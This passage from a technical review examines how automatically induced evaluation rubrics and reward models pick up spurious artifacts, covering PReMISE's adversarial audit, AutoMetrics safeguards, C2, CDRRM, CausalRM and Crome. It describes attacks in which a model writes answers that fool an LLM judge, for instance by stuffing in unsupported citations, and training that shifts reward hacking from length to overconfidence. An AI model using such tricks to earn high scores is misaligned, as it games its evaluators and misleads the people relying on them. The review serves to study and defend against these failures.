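Eigler and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the model that damages the texts and the metric under test may have a similar design or similar training data. They consider this critical mainly when the same model also acts as the judge. They avoided that problem in their own experiments by testing only metrics that compare a text with a reference, and no LLM judges, so their results don't carry over directly to metrics like those of AutoMetrics.

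In metric induction, one model often writes the criteria and applies them. If it also writes the damaged outputs, the test measures whether the metric agrees with the model's idea of a bad answer. A model that doesn't notice when a user has left out the interest rate is unlikely to think of inventing one as a way to damage an output, so the fault will be missing from both the criteria and the test. Using another model from the same family may not be enough, because judges tend to favour systems trained on data from related models.

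### PReMISE's four-part audit

Attacking a metric can reveal weaknesses that nobody suspected. PReMISE, the method by Roy and colleagues that learns criteria from pairs of answers, includes an attack as part of a wider audit. The audit works on any set of criteria, whoever wrote them, and always tests them together with a judge, since the same criteria can produce different scores with different judges. It has four axes:

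- Structural adequacy is about the wording. Three models vote on whether a criterion covers a single behaviour, is free of contradictions, has a clear scope, and describes something concrete that a judge can observe in the conversation.
- Reliability is about consistency. The audit measures whether three judges agree, whether one judge changes its verdict when it runs again, and whether paraphrasing a criterion changes the scores.
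- Preference fit is about the labels. It includes how often the criteria apply, how many independent qualities they measure, and how often a judge using them picks the preferred answer.
- Adversarial robustness is about whether a bad answer can earn a high score.

For the last axis, an attacking model reads a criterion and writes answers that should score well while violating its purpose. The judge scores them from 0 to 10. A third model, which sees neither the attack strategy nor the judge's score, decides whether each high-scoring answer is really an exploit. The verified fool rate is the share of attacks that succeed:

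VFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[scoreᵢ ≥ 7] × vᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if the third model confirms the exploit and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of attacks per criterion, 500. For example, if a criterion requires evidence for every claim, the attacker can write an answer full of citations and technical vocabulary that don't support its claims. A high score for that answer would show that the judge responds to the appearance of evidence.

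Roy and colleagues compared PReMISE with five other ways of producing criteria, on four preference datasets. No method was best on every axis. The results also show that judges can agree on a metric's scores even when the metric is easy to exploit. On HH-RLHF, judges using criteria from a method called Inverse CAI had an agreement of 0.805 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 69% of the attacks on those criteria succeeded.

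The fool rates are approximate. In a sample of 42 high-scoring answers, the verifying model flagged 22 as exploits, and a panel of three people agreed on 16 of them. The panel also found three exploits that the model had missed. A rate can also be low because a method's criteria rarely apply, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. Auto-Rubric had the lowest rate among the rival methods, at about 30%, but its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average on the one dataset where the researchers measured applicability for all the methods.

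### When criteria fit only their own dataset

Part of the preference-fit axis is source specificity. For each prompt, a model decides which criteria are relevant, without seeing any answer. Applicability is the average share that are relevant, and source specificity is the difference between two such averages:

Source specificity = applicability on the source dataset − applicability on a foreign dataset

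PReMISE's criteria for UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers, applied to 57.7% of the dataset's own prompts and 50.2% of prompts from outside it. The difference, called specificity, was about 0.08. AgentEval, which writes criteria from a task description, had a specificity of −0.06 because its general criteria applied slightly more often to the outside prompts.

Roy and colleagues treat high specificity as a merit because it means the criteria have captured something distinctive about the source. That suits their goal of explaining the preferences in a given dataset. But a team that wants to score new outputs has reason to worry about high specificity, because criteria that describe accidents of the training examples would also apply less often elsewhere.

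The highest reported value is 0.30, for criteria from Arena-Expert-5K, a set of expert users' requests, after one of PReMISE's repairs. These criteria applied 58.1% of the time on Arena-Expert-5K and 28.2% of the time on UltraFeedback. The cause may be harmless. The criteria that PReMISE first found on Arena-Expert-5K include valid, executable code and exact numerical values, which matter for technical requests but are irrelevant to many others. If this explains the difference, the criteria are valid in a narrow domain, and the team only has to state that domain.

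Low specificity doesn't show that a rubric is sound either. The title of the Japanese travel rubric, "Cultural and Local Integration", applies to almost any trip, so a test based on prompts alone could find the rubric equally relevant to Sapporo and Kauai. The problem is how the rubric scores a plan once the judge has decided it applies.

A team can learn more by comparing the training requests with later requests to the same product than with a dataset from another source. A criterion that applied to most of the training requests but applies to few of the later ones is probably specific to the training sample. A difference from another source's dataset can't show this, since the two datasets may serve different purposes.

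### Two repairs and what they achieved

One of PReMISE's two ways to repair a set of criteria is to change how they are selected. The original procedure favours criteria on which many pairs of answers differ, but those criteria may not identify the preferred answer. For example, two answers nearly always differ in length, but the longer one may be preferred only half the time. The repair scores both answers in each pair and keeps a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher on it often enough.

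The other repair rewrites the criteria that attackers can exploit. A model receives examples of the judge's mistakes and chooses from seven kinds of edit, such as limiting when a criterion applies, listing surface features that earn no credit, or capping the score of an answer with a fatal flaw. The system accepts a rewrite only if it lowers the fool rate on held-out data without reducing reliability by more than a set amount.

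| PReMISE criteria | Judge accuracy | Fool rate | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| As discovered | 65.0% | 46.4% | 0.531 |
| After selection | 68.6% | 43.2% | 0.499 |
| After rewriting, with the reliability limit | 64.9% | 36.0% | 0.519 |
| After rewriting, without the limit | 64.8% | 29.9% | 0.488 |

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the judge picks the preferred answer. The two main results, a rise in accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% and a drop in the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, came from different sets of criteria. Rewriting left accuracy almost unchanged, and selection lowered the fool rate only slightly. When Roy and colleagues applied both repairs with the reliability limit, the fool rate averaged about 38% over the four datasets.

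The gain in accuracy looks smaller when compared with a judge given no criteria. Roy and colleagues tested three judges with two prompt formats each. In one of the six combinations, the judge without criteria often failed to give a usable answer. Across the other five, average accuracy was 68.7% without criteria, 65.1% with the discovered criteria and 68.5% with the selected ones. The discovered criteria made the judges less accurate, and selection recovered nearly all of the loss.

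Most of the gain also came from UltraFeedback. Averaged over the judges and formats, selection raised accuracy by about 10.5 percentage points on that dataset and by only one or two points on each of the others. The preferences in UltraFeedback came from an AI model, so the selected criteria may partly describe that model's preferences rather than quality. Selection can't separate the two, because it keeps any criterion that agrees with the recorded preferences. If people or models consistently preferred an artifact, selection would keep a criterion that rewards it.

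Rewriting is more promising against artifacts because the attacks break the usual link between a surface feature and quality. With the reliability limit, the fool rate fell on all four datasets, by 6.5 to 15.9 percentage points. But it remains high, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed.

### What a reader can find

Someone who knows the field can often spot a bad criterion without running a test, because they can think of cases that aren't in the data. A travel agent would question the need for links in every plan and the relevance of KFC to Hawaii. Someone who works with the airline's policy would correct the membership rubric's mistakes about business class. Ryan and colleagues recommend this review because experts can remove spurious metrics that the automatic filter misses. They did not test how many such metrics experts find.

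Spurious criteria are harder to notice when they sound plausible. A criterion for conciseness reads the same whether it matched the labels for a good reason or by luck. "Escalation appropriateness" sounds like good customer service, and a reader would have to know the airline's policy well to notice the rubric's mistake about refusals. Readers also can't tell from a criterion's wording what the judge will respond to. For example, a judge given a criterion for rich local detail may mostly reward length. AutoMetrics lets users read the judge's reasoning, which can help, although a judge can give a sensible explanation for a score that depends on something else.

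Reviewers may also defer to criteria that look professional. In the RubricBench study, people chose the better answer much less often with a model's rubrics than with human-written ones, which suggests that they often followed the model's faulty rubrics. It is therefore better to show reviewers outputs along with the criteria, including a poor output that scored well and a good one that scored badly.

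A list of known faults gives the reviewer something more definite to look for. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, provide one called RIFT, with nine ways in which a rubric can fail:

- subjective language
- checks that have no evidence to rest on
- several requirements in one criterion
- missing criteria
- criteria that don't match the task
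- excessive rigidity
- redundancy
- criteria that an answer can satisfy without doing the work
- weights that don't reflect importance

None of these specifically addresses where a criterion came from. The Japanese rubric would probably count as rigid or as mismatched with the task, and a reviewer would still have to work out that the training examples caused the problem.

To test whether software can recognise the faults, Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and command-line tasks and damaged them in known ways. A classifier that used 17 numerical signals, such as how relevant and how repetitive the criteria were, identified the fault correctly 75.0% of the time. A language model that just read the rubric was correct 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, which makes it little use for deciding which criteria to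 remove.

The comparison favours the classifier, which used changes in the signals from the undamaged version of the same rubric. A team with a newly induced metric has no such version. The classifier also never had to recognise a sound rubric, because all its examples were damaged. The relevance signal can also mislead, since merging several criteria into one raised measured relevance but made the rubric worse.

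The most striking result concerns the undamaged rubrics. Aich and colleagues had a panel vote on whether each criterion was essential to the task and compared the votes with the experts' weights. For N panel members, of whom n call a criterion essential, its content validity ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The value is 1 if everyone calls the criterion essential and −1 if nobody does. In 12 of the 60 rubrics, either the weights or the votes were the same for every criterion, so the correlation between weight and necessity was undefined. Of the other 48, ten had a negative correlation, meaning they tended to give more credit for less essential criteria. The average correlation was weak, at about 0.2.

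However, GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel. With five votes, the ratio can take only six values, so a small negative correlation may mean little. The experts may also have been right and the model wrong, especially since model-written rubrics often leave out requirements that people consider important. The result is better evidence of disagreement about weights than of mistakes by the experts.

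The weights in an induced metric deserve at least as much attention, since they come from correlations with a few labels and not from a judgment of how important each criterion is. A simple precaution is to have an expert rank the criteria by importance before seeing the weights. In the travel metric, the feasibility criterion has only 18% of the total weight, less than half the combined weight of the two overlapping criteria for local culture. If the weights were shares of a total score, an infeasible plan might still get 82% of the points.

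## Preventing and removing artifacts

Keeping artifacts out of the data is usually better than deleting a bad criterion later. A team's first decision is how to spend its budget for examples.

### More tasks, fewer runs

Ryan and colleagues based their airline metric on 200 runs spread over 25 requests. The table shows the effective sample size for other ways of dividing 200 runs, at two plausible values of the within-task correlation ρ.

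| Tasks × runs | Effective examples, ρ = 0.4 | Effective examples, ρ = 0.8 | Pairs of runs on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 8 | 53 | 30 | 700 |
| 50 × 4 | 91 | 59 | 300 |
| 100 × 2 | 143 | 111 | 100 |
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

One run per task gives the most independent examples, but nobody can check whether the metric separates a good run from a bad one on the same request. Two runs per task are a reasonable compromise, though only pairs with one success and one failure help with that check. If the agent succeeds half the time, the expected share of such pairs is (1 − ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation between the two runs' outcomes. Of 100 pairs, about 30 would be useful at a ρ of 0.4 and 10 at 0.8.

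A new task costs more than a new run, because someone has to write the request and work out the correct result. Let c_t be the cost of a task and c_r the cost of a run. A standard result from survey sampling gives the number of runs per task that minimises the variance of an average for a fixed total cost:

m = √( (c_t / c_r) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

If a task costs ten times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task is about four when ρ is 0.4 and one or two when ρ is 0.8. Eight runs would be best only if a task cost about 43 times as much as a run when ρ is 0.4, or 256 times as much when ρ is 0.8. Ratios that high are possible when runs are cheap and an expert writes the tasks. Ryan and colleagues had already used all of τ-bench's airline tasks, so they would have had to write new ones to get more variety.

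The same reasoning favours several generating models over one, as long as their outputs really differ. Having one model write the criteria and an unrelated one apply them could keep the two from sharing the same preferences, but Ryan and colleagues found that a metric performs worse when a different model runs it.

### Good and bad outputs from every source

If every output from one source is good, anything that identifies the source predicts the label. A metric that recognises only the request has a correlation of 0 with the labels if every request has the same share of good outputs. A team should therefore select good and bad outputs in similar proportions from every request, generator and template.

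Low temperatures make it harder to get both successes and failures on the same request. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time overall and its chances on different requests follow a beta distribution, a common model for such data. With 25 requests and eight runs each, about 18 requests would have mixed results if the correlation between runs on the same request (ρ) were 0.4, but only about six would if it were 0.8. Raising the temperature or adding a stronger and a weaker agent would produce more mixed results. But if the stronger agent supplied all the successes, its style would predict success and become an artifact.

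Balancing discards the requests on which the agent always fails, which may be the ones the team most needs to understand. The remaining sample no longer reflects how hard real requests are.

### Comparing synthetic trajectories with real ones

Synthetic trajectories can contain both good and bad outputs and still not resemble real use. In *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) find that most studies judge generated data only by how much it helps a downstream model, and that methods for examining the data directly are less developed.

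Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, provide such methods for agents that use tools. They measure three properties:

- Validity is the share of examples whose tool calls and final answers accomplish the task.
- Fidelity is similarity to real data. For example, precision is the share of synthetic examples that lie close to a real one, and recall is the share of real examples that lie close to a synthetic one. Other measures compare how often each tool appears and which tool follows which.
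- Diversity is mainly the Vendi score, exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between examples, divided by the number of examples. The score is 1 if all the examples are identical and equals their number if no two are alike.

One of their experiments is much like rerunning an agent on the same request. They took T1, a set of 225 conversations about tourist attractions, and replaced a growing share of the conversations with copies of a single one. An agent then produced new tool calls and answers for every copy.

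| Share of copies | Diversity of requests | Diversity of tool calls | Precision of answers | Recall of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 6.7 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 6.5 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 5.9 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 5.6 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Precision stays high because each answer is realistic on its own. The diversity of the tool calls hardly falls either, even when all 225 trajectories come from one request. A team that checked only how varied its trajectories were could miss the problem entirely, so it should measure the requests as well. (On BFCL, another benchmark, the diversity of tool calls did collapse, from 52 to 1.)

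High diversity isn't enough either. When Wang and colleagues masked 90% of the words in the T1 conversations and had a model fill the gaps, the diversity of the requests rose from 9.8 to 25.0, but the precision of the answers fell to 0.24.

They also simulated repairing a dataset after removing most conversations about four types of attraction, which lowered a combined diversity score from 0.72 to 0.48. Replacing keywords, such as "art" with "sporting", raised the score to 0.65 but lowered validity from 1.0 to 0.82, because a request for sporting attractions might still lead to a question about museums. Writing new conversations with GPT-4o-mini raised diversity to 0.70 and kept validity at 0.99 and fidelity at 0.94. When a small Llama model wrote the conversations, fidelity was only 0.71.

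Low-fidelity synthetic tasks can change which agent looks better. On the original T1 tasks, two agents succeeded 64% and 96% of the time. On tasks that a small Nemotron model wrote at a temperature of 0.5, they did about equally well, succeeding 32% and 30% of the time.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the measures cost under $5 per dataset with a small commercial model. However, measuring fidelity requires some real data, and these experiments used published benchmarks in its place. SynAE also compares whole datasets without separating good outputs from bad ones. A team inducing a metric should run the comparison separately for each group, because a difference from real data matters most when it affects only one of them.

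### The safeguards in AutoMetrics

AutoMetrics uses three defences while fitting a metric. One removes generated criteria with negative weights. If pure-noise criteria are equally likely to get a positive or a negative weight, this filter removes about half of those the regression selects. It does not remove criteria that correlate positively by chance.

The filter also acts only after the regression has selected five metrics. If all five were noise with independent signs, an average of 2.5 would pass the filter, and at least one would pass 97% of the time, leaving the system with a metric to recommend.

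The number of criteria the filter removes can help estimate how many of the remaining ones are spurious. In the airline experiment, the filter dropped two of the five criteria because their correlations were negative, which Ryan and colleagues cite as a reason for having it. But if chance produces positive and negative correlations equally often, about two of the three remaining criteria may also be there by chance. This estimate is very rough because there are so few criteria.

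A negative weight can also have a systematic cause. The airline labels sometimes give credit for doing nothing, so a criterion that rewards completing the customer's request could correlate negatively with them. The filter would then remove a real sign of quality and keep the artifact. It could also remove a good criterion by chance, since a criterion with a true tau of 0.145 would have a negative tau on 37 labels about 10% of the time.

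The second safeguard leaves out the older metrics when there are fewer than 80 examples. Reducing the pool from 30 candidates to 17 barely lowers the highest correlation expected by chance, so most of the benefit must come from the generated criteria predicting better on new tasks. This default puts users at a disadvantage if they have few labels and their task already has a good purpose-built metric, because it excludes that metric.

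This safeguard counts rows rather than tasks. The 200 airline trajectories were well above the threshold, so Ryan and colleagues had to choose the generated-only mode themselves. A threshold on the number of tasks or the effective sample size would be safer.

AutoMetrics warns users when the correlation has a p-value above 0.05. With 200 independent success-or-failure labels, any tau above about 0.11 avoids the warning. If the 200 trajectories are equivalent to only 53 independent ones, the threshold should be about 0.22, and if they are equivalent to 30, about 0.30. Shuffling the labels by task would give a sounder warning but would take much more computation.

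### Pruning criteria or writing better ones

The simplest way to repair an existing metric is to delete criteria. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, tested how deletion affects accuracy. In the existing rubric data they examined, most examples had at least seven criteria. They masked one to three of these at random, retrained the reward model on the rest, and measured its accuracy on validation data. Accuracy stayed between 95.2% and 95.7%, and the largest change from the baseline was 0.42 percentage points.

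The paper concludes that many of the criteria are redundant. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained without criteria, so the model may have relied mainly on the answers themselves. Neither random deletion nor a validation set of the same kind as the training data can show which criteria are spurious.

A team could drop the Japanese rubric from the travel metric, keep the general criterion on local culture and probably lose little agreement with the labels, because the two overlap. But if two criteria share an artifact, deleting one leaves the artifact in place.

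The alternative is to generate better criteria by comparing answers. In CDRRM, a model first analyses the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt and must quote the passages that support each point. A second step turns the differences into a short list of criteria, which the system keeps only if a judge using it picks the preferred answer. With a criteria generator trained on 3,000 examples, an 8B judge that was not fine-tuned for judging scored 81.1% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is more polished. The best earlier rubric-based model in the comparison scored 71.9%.

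Because both answers respond to the same prompt, the topic can't explain why one is better. A team using AutoMetrics could add this protection by showing the model good and bad runs of the same request. The check on the finished list of criteria protects less, because a criterion that rewards an artifact passes whenever the artifact predicts the label.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, also train on bad rubrics. For each pair of answers, a model writes 16 rubrics, and the system measures how each one changes a judge's preference for the correct answer:

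m(r) = log p(correct answer | r) − log p(wrong answer | r)

Let m₀ be the value of m(r) when no rubric is used. A rubric is helpful if m(r) is above both 0 and m₀, and misleading if it is below both. The strongest example of each kind is used to train a generator to write helpful rubrics and a judge to recognise misleading ones. If the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it decides without one.

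In a blind review, the authors looked for faults in 80 rubrics from the original model, Qwen3-8B, and 80 from the trained generator.

| Fault | Original model | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing key constraints | 21.3% | 10.0% |
| Irrelevant criteria | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| Contradictory | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Ambiguous | 33.8% | 5.0% |
| Over-constrained | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| No fault | 35.0% | 52.5% |

An over-constrained rubric requires things the request doesn't call for, such as the links in the Japanese travel rubric. The number of over-constrained rubrics rose from 10 to 15. This could easily be chance, but a plausible cause is that training rewards criteria that separate two particular answers, and unnecessary details can do that very well. This side effect is worrying for metric induction because an over-constrained criterion may look precise to a reviewer.

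C2's judge can reject rubrics, which helps when many are bad. As the share of low-quality rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of an ordinary judge based on Qwen3-8B fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. C2 takes about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long per example. Its training also used 5,000 preference pairs, far more than AutoMetrics users have, so they would have to use a generator trained on other data.

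### Reward models that ignore non-causal features

Durmus and colleagues trained a metric to ignore copied text, but they had to specify that feature in advance. Two newer reward models are designed to avoid this step.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* introduces CausalRM, a reward model that splits its internal representation of an answer into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part. It predicts the reward from the causal part alone, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so the rest of the information must go into the non-causal part. An adversary tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and the model is trained to make those predictions fail.

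The researchers planted an opening phrase mostly in the preferred training answers, then tested each model on data where the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost compared with training on clean data.

| Reward model | Loss on the original dataset | Loss on four other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.4 | 5.8 |
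| GoalRM | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| InfoRM | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| CausalRM | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The result is strong, but the labels "causal" and "non-causal" overstate what the split achieves. The planted phrase predicts preference in the training data, so the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal part, and using it improves the reward prediction on that data. The protection more likely comes from the limit on information, since InfoRM avoids most of the loss with such a limit and no split.

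That limit can reduce accuracy. A language model trained in mathematics with InfoRM gave 48.0% correct answers on two standard tests, compared with 67.8% when trained with the standard reward model. Training with CausalRM resulted in 74.0%, so the loss isn't inevitable.

The other model, Crome, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, is trained on extra pairs of answers. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question and rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. Some pairs are also matched with an unrelated question and labeled as ties. Since neither response answers that question, the reward model learns not to prefer one for its length or style.

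On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the best version of Crome scored 87.8%, and its strongest rival, RRM, scored 82.5%. Most of the gain was in safety and reasoning. On ordinary chat, Crome did slightly worse than RRM in five of six comparisons, and on difficult chat it scored up to 3.3 points lower in three of them. One possible reason is that style is part of what makes a casual answer good, but the experiments don't test this. Crome also depends on the language model naming the right qualities, and generated rubrics often miss some. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) keeps the older approach and adds counterfactual examples aimed at specific known biases.

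### What removal can cost

Suppressing one artifact can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for long answers from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. The penalty caused these changes, since the same training without it changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

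The usual repair is to estimate how strongly the reward depends on length in a fixed dataset and subtract that amount. The dependence disappears on that dataset, but training moves the system towards answers unlike those in the dataset, where another feature may earn the reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on the fixed dataset can distinguish a successful repair from a shift to another artifact or from an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed was reported with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

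One recommended check is to let at least two systems optimise against the repaired reward, then measure correctness along with length, confidence and flattery. For an airline agent, a team could also measure the rates of refusals and transfers. If the team removed the escalation rubric and transfers fell while unjustified refusals rose, the repair would only have replaced one problem with another. This check matters less for a metric that nobody optimises against.

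Removing a suspected artifact can also remove useful information about quality. The membership rubric has 41% of the total weight in the airline metric, and its score may partly reflect the type of request. But it also covers real mistakes, such as giving a customer the wrong baggage allowance. Correcting the rubric against the airline's policy and limiting it to conversations that involve membership would preserve this information.

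Broader data has a similar drawback. The translation metric Specialist did much worse when its examples came from other sentences. An airline metric trained partly on shop conversations might likewise keep only the criteria that apply to both and lose the rules on baggage and cancellations. The additional tasks should therefore come from the domain where the metric will be used, such as new requests from the same airline's customers.
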